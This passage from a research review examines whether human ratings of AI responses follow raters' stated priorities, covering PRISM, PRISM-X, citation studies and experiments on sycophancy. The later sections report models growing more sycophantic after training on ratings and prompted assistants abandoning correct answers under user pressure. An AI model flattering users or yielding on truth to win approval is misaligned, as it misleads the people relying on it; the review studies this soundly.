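Examining the responses' features before the ratings also shows which preferences a dataset can measure. If both responses in every pair are equally polite, raters' choices can't show whether they prefer politeness. Movva and colleagues compared PRISM with Community Alignment, a newer dataset whose raters received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four responses intended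 to reflect different values, so they differ more in content. If researchers find no preference for some value in PRISM, that may be because its responses hardly differed on it.

Movva and colleagues also estimated how much weights vary between individual raters in Community Alignment. They assumed that individual weights follow a bell curve around the average, which keeps a few odd choices from producing an extreme estimate for one person. Raters disagreed most about paragraphs and bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Fitting a personal weight for this feature, using up to 16 conversations per person, improved predictions of that person's other choices by only about 1%. PRISM's raters typically had six conversations each.

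### Why a principle that fits may not be the reason

Inverse constitutional AI produced the principle "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". The principle applied to nearly all PRISM choices and matched 58% of those it applied to. Raters probably didn't follow that rule, but they may have chosen longer responses because they contained more information or answered more of the question. Findeis and colleagues stress that their principles only correlate with people's choices and can't be used to determine people's reasons for them.

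Movva and colleagues found an even more misleading pattern in Community Alignment, where emphasising sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. When they read the conversations, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the question. Three quarters of the raters also placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The result therefore doesn't show hostility to environmentalism, since raters can care about the environment and still mark down irrelevant advice about it.

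Developers have to worry about such a pattern whatever its cause, because a reward model trained on these choices could learn to penalise sustainability even where it is relevant. But anyone comparing ratings with stated priorities needs to know the cause, because otherwise they may wrongly report that the two conflict.

One way to look for causes is to ask raters. Some people in Community Alignment wrote down why they chose a response, and in 60% of cases at least one of the pair's active features matched the explanation, compared with 33% for randomly selected inactive features. That is encouraging, although people often can't explain their own choices accurately. Wojtowicz and colleagues showed people the preferences their model had inferred from each choice and let them correct the inferences. Using the corrections improved predictions of later choices, which suggests that people know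 something about their reasons that their choices alone don't reveal. Those experiments covered moral dilemmas and films, not ratings of AI responses.

An experiment can give stronger evidence. If researchers randomly show people either a response or a copy with one false date, a difference in average scores can be attributed to the date. Many features are harder to isolate. Adding an example to a response, for instance, also makes it longer.

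## Do ratings follow the rater's own stated priorities?

Raters who say an attribute is more important to them tend to give higher scores to AI models that other people found strong on it. But they don't reliably give higher scores to responses that contain more of the words or phrases researchers use to measure the attribute. Knowing a rater's stated priorities hardly helps predict which response they will prefer. Almost all of this evidence comes from PRISM, and most of it from the working paper that Chen and colleagues released in October 2026. According to *PEARL* (2026), a paper on learning individual preferences, PRISM is the only public dataset in which people both answer a preference survey and give numerical ratings to several responses to the same prompt.

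### PRISM's own comparison

Kirk and colleagues made the first comparison when they released the dataset. Raters had judged the answers they chose and said how much each attribute had mattered in the choice. The researchers averaged these judgements for each rater and correlated the averages with the importance the rater had given each attribute in the survey. The correlations were weak, so a rater who placed the creativity slider near the top was only slightly more likely than others to say later that creativity had influenced a choice.

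Raters may still have described their priorities accurately. Kirk and colleagues point out that someone may care about safety but never have a conversation in which it comes up, or may find none of the answers safe.

The averages for the whole sample, which Chen and colleagues report, are more consistent than the answers of individual raters.

| Attribute | Importance in the survey | Importance in choosing an answer | How well the chosen answer did |
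|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 89.6 | 82.6 | 81.6 |
| Factuality | 88.7 | 79.4 | 79.2 |
| Fluency | 86.8 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| Safety | 80.5 | 72.1 | 85.1 |
| Diversity | 76.0 | 66.0 | 68.8 |
| Creativity | 69.8 | 62.1 | 63.7 |
| Values | 54.2 | 67.0 | 74.2 |

The same four attributes score highest in the survey and as reasons for choosing an answer. Most attributes score lower as reasons than in the survey, with factuality falling from 88.7 to 79.4 and creativity from 69.8 to 62.1. The exception is values, which rises from 54.2 to 67.0.

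The way PRISM collected the data could produce much of this rise, so the rise is weak evidence that people care more about their own values than they admit. About 60% of the conversations were supposed to be about the rater's values or a controversial subject. Raters could also mark an attribute as not applicable, and they did so for values in 21% of the conversations on free topics, compared with 5% to 7% of the others. The average of 67.0 therefore leaves out many conversations in which values mattered least.

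All three columns also contain self-reports, including raters' reasons for choosing an answer. To find out whether scores follow stated priorities, researchers have to analyse the scores.

### What raises a score

Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 opening responses that 1,396 raters had scored in 7,978 conversations. In a typical conversation, the highest-scoring answer to the same opening prompt was 52 points above the lowest.

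The analysis uses twelve features computed from the text of each response. Seven are text proxies, meant to stand for the attributes in the survey. The other five describe properties that have no item in the survey. The weights below come from the regression introduced earlier and are in points of score per standard deviation of the feature.

| Feature | Attribute it stands for | Weight |
|---|---|---|
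| Relevance (similarity in meaning to the prompt) | Helpfulness | 3.69 |
| Coherence (few cut-off endings, repetitions or invented lines of dialogue) | Fluency | 1.58 |
| Similarity in meaning to the rater's self-description | Values | 0.83 |
| Viewpoint markers, such as "on the other hand" | Diversity | 0.65 |
| Caution markers, such as "risk" or "be careful" | Safety | 0.05 |
| Variety of vocabulary | Creativity | −0.07 |
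| Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | Factuality | −0.51 |
| Length | None | 5.56 |
| Lists, headings and bold lines | None | 1.93 |
| Positive sentiment | None | 0.19 |
| Praise or validation, such as "great question" | None | 0.09 |
| Refusals and disclaimers, such as "as an AI" | None | −2.14 |

Length has the largest weight, at 5.56 points. Chen and colleagues measured it on a logarithmic scale, so an increase from 40 to 80 words counts as much as one from 80 to 160. Relevance comes second, refusal language lowers scores, and caution markers make almost no difference.

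The five features without a survey item explain at least as much of the variation in scores within a conversation as the seven text proxies. The model that wrote a response and the response's position on the screen account for 19.5% of this variation. Adding the text proxies raises this to 22.6%, adding the other five features instead raises it to 23.1%, and adding both sets raises it to 25.6%. About three quarters of the variation remains unexplained. Some may be noise, and some may come from qualities that none of these features capture, such as whether a claim is true.

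Some of these averages vary with the type of conversation. On controversial subjects, the weight on length was 1.68 points higher than in conversations on free topics, and the penalty for refusal language was 1.18 points smaller. A rater who mostly discussed politics could therefore seem to care more about length than one who mostly asked for recipes.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* that length does not predict preference, because raters preferred the response with more words in only 50.8% of 66,540 pairs. This seems to contradict the result on length. Their test used raters with at least 100 comparisons each, far more than PRISM's raters made, so the pairs almost certainly come from Community Alignment, where one model wrote all the responses. Raters may reward length less when the same model wrote both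 responses. In the later turns of PRISM's conversations, where raters also compared two responses from the same model, the weight on length fell to 1.84. Eldagla and colleagues also did not hold other features constant, so both results can be right.

### Measuring the match

A large average weight doesn't show that ratings follow priorities. Raters could all reward relevance equally, whatever importance they gave to helpfulness. Chen and colleagues therefore let each weight vary with the rater's stated priority:

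weight for a given rater = β + (γ × the rater's stated priority)

Here β (beta) is the weight for a rater who gives the attribute average importance, and γ (gamma) is how much the weight rises as the stated priority rises. A positive γ means that raters who say they care more about the attribute also reward it more. If γ is zero, a rater's stated priority does not help predict the weight.

The main analysis uses relative priorities, because some people put every slider near the top. Chen and colleagues subtract a rater's average across the seven attributes from each of that rater's answers, then divide by the standard deviation of those answers. Suppose Ana's sliders average 80 and Tomas's average 70, both with a standard deviation of 10. Her 95 for factuality becomes +1.5, and his 60 becomes −1. With an invented β of 2 and γ of 0.5, Ana's weight on factuality would be 2 + (0.5 × 1.5) = 2.75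 points, and Tomas's would be 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. This method can't use the 33 raters who gave all seven attributes the same importance, which leaves 1,363.

Before estimating any of these models, Chen and colleagues predicted in writing that γ would be positive on average across the seven text proxies. The estimate was 0.09 points, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.25, so the data did not support the prediction. They also randomly shuffled the priorities among raters 1,000 times, and the real priorities did not produce a reliably higher average γ than the shuffled ones.

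Ratings came closest to following stated priorities for helpfulness. Raters who considered helpfulness relatively more important gave more weight to relevance (γ = 0.69), but this result was not statistically significant after correction for testing seven attributes. It was significant when Chen and colleagues used the original slider positions instead of relative priorities. The estimate for factuality was −0.30 with a standard error of 0.28, so the true value could easily be zero.

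### The same attributes measured in three ways

Text proxies are crude. The one for factuality counts numbers and capitalised words, so an answer that dates the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1988 scores the same as one that correctly gives 1989. Nobody independently checked whether the responses were accurate or their warnings appropriate.

Chen and colleagues tested how closely each proxy matched raters' perceptions of the answers they chose. Coherence had a small association with how well written an answer seemed (0.09 in standardised units, where 1 would be a perfect match), as did viewpoint markers with how many viewpoints it seemed to cover (0.08). The proxies for factuality, helpfulness and safety had almost no association with the corresponding perceptions (0.01, 0.01 and −0.01). Longer answers seemed more factual (0.09), and answers with lists and headings seemed more helpful (0.07).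 Because the factuality proxy is almost unrelated to what raters regard as factual, a poor proxy may explain why their ratings did not appear to follow their stated priorities.

Chen and colleagues therefore measured the same seven attributes in two more ways. The first is a fitted combination of all twelve features. For factuality, a feature gets more weight if it better predicts how factual raters judged their chosen answer to be. Length would get a lot of weight and caution words less, regardless of what a researcher might have guessed.

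The second is a perceived profile, which describes a model instead of a single response. A model's profile for factuality is the average factuality that other raters saw in its answers. People who care a lot about facts might judge factuality systematically differently, so Chen and colleagues first removed the part of each judgement that the rater's own priorities could predict. They built the fitted combinations and the profiles from a random half of the raters and tested them on the other half, who did not know the profiles existed.

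The match between priorities and ratings depends heavily on which measure is used.

| Measure of the attributes | Average γ, estimated separately | Average γ, all three in one model |
|---|---|---|
| Text proxies | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Fitted combinations of features | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Perceived profiles | 0.93 | 0.85 |

For the same people and the same scores, ratings appear to follow stated priorities when the analysis uses only the perceived profiles, but not when it uses only the text proxies.

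Only the difference between proxies and profiles is statistically reliable. When Chen and colleagues repeated the whole procedure on resampled sets of raters, the 95% interval for that difference ran from 0.16 to 1.12. The fitted combinations fall between the two and can't be reliably distinguished from either.

A poor measure can make a real match look weak. Suppose raters' priorities match their ratings with a true γ of 0.93, but a proxy correlates at only 0.1 with the quality that raters respond to. If the rest of the proxy is noise, the estimated γ shrinks in proportion, to about 0.09, which is close to the estimates from the text proxies. This doesn't prove that noise explains those estimates, but it shows why a γ near zero is weak evidence about people's self-knowledge unless the measure is good.

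### Does the match reflect particular attributes?

The seven perceived profiles could all reflect one general judgement of quality. If raters find a model factual, they usually also find it helpful, fluent and creative, and across the 21 models the average correlation between the profiles is 0.92.

Chen and colleagues tested whether it matters which profile is paired with which priority by deliberately mismatching them, for instance by pairing the importance of factuality with the profile for another attribute. They shifted the profiles along the list of seven attributes by one to six places, which gave six mismatched pairings. The average γ over the six was −0.06 and the largest was 0.28, compared with 0.93 for the correct pairing. In a separate check, they subtracted each model's general quality from its profiles, and the average γ fell to 0.29 but was still clearly above zero.

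So the match does concern particular attributes, but it is stronger for some than for others. In the model with all three measures, γ for the perceived profiles was 1.50 for helpfulness, 1.43 for fluency and 0.71 for factuality. It was 0.31 for creativity and 0.17 for values, neither distinguishable from zero. Creativity and values are among the attributes whose importance raters disagreed about most in the survey, so the match isn't strongest for the attributes on which raters' stated priorities differ most.

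Even a γ of 0.93 is modest. One rater might place an attribute one standard deviation above their own average priority, and another might place it one below. If the profiles are on the same scale as the features, a model one standard deviation stronger on that attribute would gain about 1.9 more points from the first rater than from the second. Scores for answers to a single prompt typically span 52 points.

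The perceived profiles also can't show that raters notice the attribute in a particular response. Every answer by GPT-4 gets the same value for factuality, even if it contains errors. Raters judged only the answers they had chosen, so a weak model's profile is based on its unusually good answers. Part of the profiles' advantage may come from averaging many people's judgements, which removes much of the noise in a measure of one response.

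Chen and colleagues planned the perceived profiles as a secondary check, but they added the comparison of the three measures after writing their plan, which they did not register publicly. Researchers who choose analyses after seeing some results have more chances to find a striking pattern. The difference between profiles and proxies appeared in all 50 random splits of the raters into halves, so it doesn't depend on a lucky split. But nobody has yet repeated the comparison with different raters or newer models.

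### Requests for shorter or longer answers

Some of the comments that raters wrote after each conversation are directly about answer length. Chen and colleagues searched for these comments with text-matching rules. They found at least one request for shorter answers from 7% of raters, and at least one for longer or more detailed answers from 24%.

For each rater, they took the share of other conversations containing a request for shorter answers and subtracted the share containing a request for longer ones. An increase from 0 to 1 in this net share predicted a weight on length 6.16 points lower. Most raters are close to zero, so a smaller difference is more realistic. Someone who asked for shorter answers in one of five other conversations, and never for longer ones, would have a weight about 1.2 points lower than someone who made no such requests. That is a noticeable reduction compared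 with the average weight of 5.56, but this person would still reward length.

The link remained when Chen and colleagues used only comments from earlier conversations, where a change of 1 in the net share corresponded to a 3.50-point drop in the weight on length. Comments from the same conversation showed no clear link with that conversation's weight. The raters' relative priorities for the seven attributes didn't predict this weight either, and the comments still predicted it when both were in the same model.

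This suggests that people can usefully describe what they reward if the question is specific enough. But the comparison with the importance sliders isn't entirely fair. A computer can count words exactly, while measuring factuality requires a doubtful proxy. Raters also commented after seeing some answers, but set their sliders before seeing any.

The rules for finding requests were also imperfect. An independent reader checked 222 comments and agreed with about three quarters of the requests the rules had flagged. The unflagged comments suggest that the rules caught only about a fifth of all requests, missing indirect ones such as a wish for more examples. Chen and colleagues also devised this analysis after writing their plan. The evidence would be more convincing if researchers asked everyone how long an answer should be before showing them any.

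### Reasons for a particular choice

Raters' reasons for choosing an answer correspond closely to their perceptions of it, but hardly at all to its measured features. For example, raters who chose an answer because it was factual usually also judged it to be factual. The standardised association between a reason and the matching perception averaged 0.55 over the seven attributes, while the association between a reason and the matching text proxy was only 0.03. Length had a slightly stronger association with the reasons (0.05), even though none of the reasons mentioned it.

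Reasons were also specific to the quality they named. Creativity as a reason was much more closely related to how creative an answer seemed than to how factual or helpful it seemed. The link was weakest for safety, at 0.20, compared with 0.58 for presenting several viewpoints. Kirk and colleagues had also found safety to be the exception in their correlations, and suggest that a safer answer may be only slightly more likely to be chosen. Raters may notice that an answer is safe without preferring it for that reason.

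These results don't show that the perceptions caused the choices. Raters answered both sets of questions together, after the conversation, and the wording was almost identical ("This response was well-written" and "I chose this response because it was well-written"). Someone who had agreed with the first statement might agree with the second to be consistent, or might come up with a plausible reason for their choice afterwards.

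### Do stated priorities help to predict choices?

To test whether the association was strong enough to be useful, Chen and colleagues also tried to predict raters' preferences in conversations they had held back. For each pair of answers with different scores, a model predicted which one the rater had scored higher. A pooled model, which learns one set of weights from other raters and applies it to everyone, was right for 65.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Chen and colleagues then added different kinds of information about the individual rater.

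| Information added to the pooled model | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stated priorities, combined with the features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Stated priorities, combined with the perceived profiles | 0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
| Reasons given in other conversations | −0.17 | −0.40 to 0.07 |
| The rater's written wishes for an AI | 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
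| The rater's own weights, from other conversations | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
| The rater's taste for particular models | 0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Comments on length, formatting and refusals in other conversations | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| No personal information, but a better pooled model | 1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

Personal information improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, or 13 more correct predictions in every 10,000. A pooled model that allows for curved relationships and interactions between features gained 1.11 points without any information about the individual. Some personal information seemed to make predictions slightly worse, which can happen when a model fits chance patterns in the data that don't recur in new conversations.

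Stated priorities made almost no difference here, even with the perceived profiles, which had shown the clearest match. These results are compatible because an effect of a point or two can be clear across nearly 30,000 scores but rarely changes which of two answers comes first, since their scores are often much further apart than that.

Adding a rater's own weights made the predicted scores a little more accurate, as measured by average squared error, but didn't improve the predicted order of the answers. This could help a researcher who wants to know how satisfied someone will be, but it doesn't help an assistant that has to choose between two responses.

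### Why six conversations are not enough

Raters seem to differ in what they reward. Chen and colleagues estimated how much weights vary between people, after allowing for variation between one person's conversations, and found the largest differences for length. Relative to the spread of each rater's own scores, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between raters. If these weights follow a bell curve, about one rater in eleven would prefer shorter answers when everything else is equal. A second method, which makes fewer assumptions, was too imprecise to confirm that the weights on length differ between people, so this result depends on the statistical model.

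It is much easier to show that raters differ than to measure how a particular rater differs. Chen and colleagues split each rater's conversations into two halves and estimated the weights separately in each. If the estimates were reliable, a rater with a high weight on length in one half would usually have a high weight on it in the other, but the correlation was only 0.018.

To test whether this meant that the differences weren't real, they simulated raters whose weights differed by exactly the estimated amounts and who had as many conversations as the real ones. The correlation for length was still only 0.044, so with so few conversations per rater, it should be near zero even when people have stable preferences. The reasons raters gave were far more consistent, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.76 across the two halves.

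A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much data would be enough. Reliability here means the share of the variation in estimated weights that reflects real differences between people:

reliability = (k × r) / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In this formula, r is the correlation between the two halves, and k is the total amount of data divided by the amount in one half. A typical rater has six conversations, so one half contains three. With r at 0.044, all six conversations (k = 2) give a reliability of about 0.08. Reaching 0.5 would take roughly 65 conversations like those in PRISM (k of about 22). *Drift* (2025), a paper on adapting AI responses to individual users, likewise concludes that PRISM has too few judgements per person to build a dependable reward model for any one participant.

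More data may still not be enough. Eldagla and colleagues used a different method, representing each response by the list of numbers that a reward model computes from its text. They then estimated one set of weights on those numbers for all raters and a personal adjustment for each rater. In Community Alignment, where the raters they studied had a median of 225 comparisons each, removing every personal adjustment barely changed the accuracy of predictions. The adjustments did not improve accuracy even for raters with at least 250 comparisons. Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable benefit in PRISM either.

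The method can detect personal preferences if they are strong enough. When Eldagla and colleagues added artificial preferences to PRISM's data, so that two groups of raters wanted opposite things, accuracy on new pairs rose from 54% to 83%. They caution that real preferences may be weaker or take a form that the method can't represent. Movva and colleagues tested a narrower personal preference in Community Alignment, the weight each rater gives to paragraphs as opposed to lists, and found a small improvement.

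People's reactions to personalised models support the same conclusion. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of PRISM's raters two years later to talk to several models without knowing which was which. One model had learned from the rater's own PRISM scores and another from everyone's. Raters liked both better than a generic model, but the personal version had only a slight advantage over the pooled one.

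## Do people reward the accuracy, honesty and creativity they ask for?

Raters usually choose the more accurate of two similar answers, but they miss many errors, and users of one site rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as relevant ones. Raters also tend to prefer agreeable assistants to candid ones, although very strong flattery adds little or nothing to that preference. In creative writing, readers' stated tastes only weakly predict which texts they choose. Most of this research compares what people in general say they want with what people in general choose, so it can't show that anyone's ratings conflict with their own priorities.

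### Accuracy when the style stays the same

Testing whether people reward accuracy itself requires answers that differ in their facts but not in length, tone or layout. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) came closest to such a test in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* They had GPT-4o mini write two answers to each of 100 factual questions. In one answer of each pair, they changed one to three facts, such as numbers, names or dates, and tried to keep the style the same. They corrected any obvious errors in the other answer. In one pair, for example, the Leaning Tower of Pisa has eight storeys in one answer and nine in the other.

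Three people then judged every pair. On average, they called 18% of the pairs ties, and when they chose, they picked the more accurate answer about 77% of the time. So roughly 63% of all judgements favoured the more accurate answer and 19% favoured the one with planted errors.

Raters who vote for the wrong answer may have missed the error. If everyone who noticed an error picked the other answer, and everyone who missed it guessed, raters would reach 77% by noticing the error in only 54% of the pairs, because they would guess right in half of the remaining 46%. But the two answers were similar, not identical, so the same 77% could also arise if some raters noticed a wrong date and still preferred that answer because it read better.

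AI judges had trouble with the same pairs, but checking helped. When Findeis and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the better answer, it picked the accurate one 63% of the time. With a tool that looked up each claim on the web, this rose to 81%. More detailed instructions, which included writing its own answer first, raised it to 78% without web search. Comparing people's ratings with and without the time and tools to check would show how much of their error comes from not noticing inaccuracies.

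Ordinary responses also differ in tone, which makes it harder for raters to reward accuracy. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which raters judged assertive responses to be more factual than they were. Even a rater who wants accuracy may therefore choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one. In the comparisons with planted errors, neither answer had the advantage of a more assertive tone.

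### Citations that don't support the claim

Citations let a rater check an answer, but they can also make it look reliable to someone who never opens them. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Search Arena*, using a website where two anonymous AI models with web search answer the same question and the user votes for one. They collected about 12,000 votes in seven weeks. For around 800 conversations, they had a language model compare each claim with the web page cited for it and label the page as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to the claim.

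They then added these citation counts to a Bradley–Terry model of the votes. Users hardly seem to have distinguished between supporting citations, which had a coefficient of 0.285, and irrelevant ones, which had a coefficient of 0.273. If two responses are otherwise evenly matched, the one with a standard deviation more supporting citations would win about 57.1% of the time. With the same advantage in irrelevant citations, it would win about 56.8% of the time.

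This result is a correlation, and responses with many citations may have other qualities that users like. The number of citations (coefficient 0.209) and the length of the response (0.334) also predicted votes across the larger dataset. The coefficient for length fell to 0.156 on simple factual questions, so users favored long answers less when they wanted a single fact.

Users' votes don't clearly show whether they care about the reliability of particular sources. Responses that cited Wikipedia tended to get slightly fewer votes, while those that cited technology sites, community blogs or social media tended to get slightly more. But when Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing responses, they found that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or, for topics like sports news, out of date. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found no significant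 effect of news outlets' quality ratings or political leanings in comparisons where both responses cited news, after allowing for length and the number of citations.

Researchers voting on answers about science were more discriminating about citations. In *SciArena* (2025), a similar site for scientific questions, citations that supported the claim were associated with more wins (coefficient 0.155), and citations that were irrelevant or contradicted it with fewer. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the site's comparisons, judged by 102 researchers. Holding length and content constant, they found that increasing the number of citations by one standard deviation lowered a response's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a more varied set of sources raised it by 1.8 points. The raters therefore preferred an answer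 that cited several papers once each to one that cited the same paper repeatedly.

Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in a much smaller dataset of 169 comparisons by 31 PhD-level raters. These raters also penalised mismatches between in-text citations and the reference list. Raters in both datasets had access to the cited sources. Their expertise, the subject matter or the way each site showed its sources might explain why they rewarded citations differently from Search Arena's users.

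People without scientific training can sometimes tell good citations from bad ones too. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) compared answers with no citations, one citation or five. People recruited online trusted answers more when they had citations, but trusted answers with five no more than answers with one. They trusted answers with randomly chosen citations less than answers with valid ones. Perhaps an odd citation is easier to spot when it is the only one, whereas Search Arena's responses typically had about six. Asking people how much they trusted an answer may also have made them look at its sources more closely than asking them to vote for the better response would.

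These studies all relate judgements to features of the responses, but none relates them to what the same raters had said about accuracy. The evidence on that still comes from Chen and colleagues' analysis of PRISM, in which raters who considered factuality more important gave somewhat higher scores to models that others found factual.

### PRISM-X: the same raters two years later

An honest assistant sometimes has to tell people that they are wrong or that their work isn't very good. Researchers therefore often study honesty by looking at sycophancy, which is flattery or excessive agreement with the user. PRISM-X, the follow-up to PRISM, recorded how much people rewarded sycophancy and whether they still stood by the instructions they had written for an AI in 2023.

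The 530 returning raters came from 52 countries. By September 2025, the share using language models every day had risen from 5% to 32%, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19% to 2%. Yet when Kirk and colleagues showed them their old instructions, 92% agreed or strongly agreed that the text still reflected their preferences. Just under half edited it, mostly with small changes. The only theme that became significantly more common was a wish for personalised guidance, which rose from 42% to 50%. People may tend to agree with their own words when they see them again, but the small edits also suggest that their wishes had changed little.

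Each rater then held four sets of conversations, one on each of these topics: any subject they liked, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. In each set, four unlabelled models answered the same opening message and the rater picked a favourite. The rater then talked to all four for at least two minutes, ranked them and scored each from 0 to 100. The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Kirk and colleagues adapted it to make the others, except that some raters' prompted model was based on a larger Llama.

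| Model | How it adapted to raters | Share of opening choices | Odds ratio against the generic model | Difference in score after the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Training on PRISM ratings, with a personal component for each rater | 31.8% | 1.46 | +5.8 |
| Pooled | Training on everyone's PRISM ratings | 28.5% | 1.31 | +4.3 |
| Generic | None | 22.0% | 1 | 0 |
| Prompted | A description of the rater in its instructions | 17.7% | 0.80 | −3.6 |

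An odds ratio here measures how strongly raters favoured a model over the generic one. It is close to the ratio of the two models' shares, which for the personal model is 31.8 / 22.0, or about 1.45. After the full conversations, the odds ratios for being a rater's top choice were 1.7 for the personal model, 1.6 for the pooled one and 0.8 for the prompted one.

The personal model scored only 1.5 points higher than the pooled model. Its lead in the opening choices was of borderline statistical significance, and the two did not differ significantly in the final rankings. When asked about a hypothetical weekly subscription, raters said they would pay 43 cents more for the personal model than for the generic one, and 33 cents more for the pooled model. Most of the benefit over the generic model therefore came from learning what raters in general like.

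Kirk and colleagues found that the prompted model's short answers, the shortest of any model's, largely explained its low ranking. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that following people's statements backfires. The model's instructions summarised written wishes, past conversations, ratings and demographic details for about half of the raters, and contained only demographic details for the rest. Kirk and colleagues also caution that they used small models and didn't optimise the prompts.

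To find out what raters were rewarding, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the models' side of each conversation on four traits, from 1 to 10. Specificity meant giving concrete, tailored content instead of platitudes. Relationship-seeking meant acting as a friend instead of a tool, for example by claiming shared experiences. Opinionatedness meant taking clear positions. Sycophancy meant agreeing too much, giving unwarranted flattery or avoiding disagreement.

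| Trait | Change in a rater's score per point of the trait | Change in the trait after training on PRISM ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +4.88 | +0.46 |
| Sycophancy | +2.25 | +0.50 |
| Relationship-seeking | +1.11 | +0.63 |
| Opinionatedness | No clear effect | −0.11 |

The effects on raters' scores come from one regression that holds length and the other three traits constant. Raters preferred more sycophantic conversations even when these were not longer or more specific than others. The changes in the last column compare the personal and pooled models with the other two. Training on what people rewarded in 2023 made the models more sycophantic, and two years later many of the same people rewarded sycophancy again.

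Sycophancy probably wasn't the main reason raters liked the trained models. Multiplying the two columns gives a rough estimate of each trait's contribution: about 2.2 points for greater specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. Length also mattered, since the trained models' opening answers were 71 characters longer on average and every 100 extra characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. When Kirk and colleagues held length constant, the personal model kept a significant advantage over the generic one, while the pooled model's advantage shrank more.

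The weight of 2.25 may overstate how much flattery pleased people. Kirk and colleagues found that users' sycophancy predicted models' later sycophancy more strongly than the reverse. Someone who already likes a model may praise it or agree with it and get more flattery in return, so part of the association may come from raters' approval producing sycophancy. GPT-5.4 also had to identify excessive agreement, which is difficult when the user is right.

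PRISM-X collected wishes and ratings from the same people, but this regression estimates a single weight on sycophancy for everyone. It shows that a group of people who mostly stand by their instructions also rewards sycophancy on average, but not whether those who asked for honesty or unwelcome truths reward it less than the rest.

In another part of PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each rater's demographic details, written instructions and description of their values, and asked it to rank the four conversations as that person would. It picked the rater's favourite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Raters gave their highest numerical score to their top-ranked model 69% of the time, so even a perfect description of their wishes probably could not have predicted every ranking. Some of GPT-4o's improvement over guessing may have come from general patterns in which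 responses people like, rather than from the raters' own words.

### Candid and flattering assistants

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by setting how an assistant behaves before anyone talks to it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4 mini:

- an objective version, with instructions to put accuracy above agreement but remain respectful
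- a mildly sycophantic version, which supported the user and criticised only gently
- a strongly sycophantic version, which put agreement above accuracy
- a baseline without special instructions

The first test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. A simulated user repeatedly challenged each answer. By the end, the objective version was right on 82% of the questions, the baseline on 60%, the mildly sycophantic version on 45% and the strongly sycophantic version on 9%. On general-knowledge questions without any pressure, all four scored between 53% and 54%, so the instructions had changed how readily the model gave in to challenges without affecting its general knowledge.

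Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. Each person talked to only one version and rated it on five-point scales. The objective version scored 0.78 points lower than the baseline for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the baseline on any of these measures.

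People penalised the version that had been best at sticking to true answers under pressure, but they never had to choose between a true answer and a false one. The policy questions have no agreed right answer, and the accuracy figures came from a different task. Naveed and Fain also note that their instructions changed the assistant's warmth and tone as well as its willingness to disagree. A person who wants honest criticism may still dislike an assistant that delivers it coldly.

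People ended 14% of discussions with the objective version less confident in their opinion than when they started, compared with 4% for the baseline. This may have been a benefit that their ratings didn't reflect if they had been overconfident, but nobody assessed whether they were, and the overall difference between versions narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. In a separate study, 198 people each used one of the four versions to get feedback on emails they had drafted, and the finished emails were of similar quality across versions.

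Many people still choose a flattering assistant when they can compare it directly with others. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. About 55% chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

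These reasons suggest that some people could tell a pleasant conversation from an informative one, and that many wanted the pleasant one at that moment. Someone who wants accurate information from an AI can still prefer a chat partner that makes them feel understood, and might choose differently when they need help with a tax return.

Flattery can also raise people's ratings of a response's quality. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated a sycophantic AI's responses about 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic AI's, whether they imagined a situation or talked to the AI live. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more, considering it more capable and more moral. An assistant could therefore get high ratings for competence partly by agreeing with people.

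More flattery doesn't always bring higher ratings. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) showed people responses to personal and work conflicts, ranging from critical to extremely sycophantic. Ratings rose from the critical responses to the neutral or mildly affirming ones, then fell when the validation became stronger. In most conditions, people didn't find the most flattering responses warmer. They recognized the flattery, rating those responses as more sycophantic.

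This may help explain why Naveed and Fain's sycophantic versions did no better than their baseline, which may already have been about as agreeable as people wanted. On three sets of opinion questions, the baseline agreed with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, where a neutral assistant would average 50%. A single weight, like the 2.25 in PRISM-X, can't show that preference peaks at a certain level of agreeableness.

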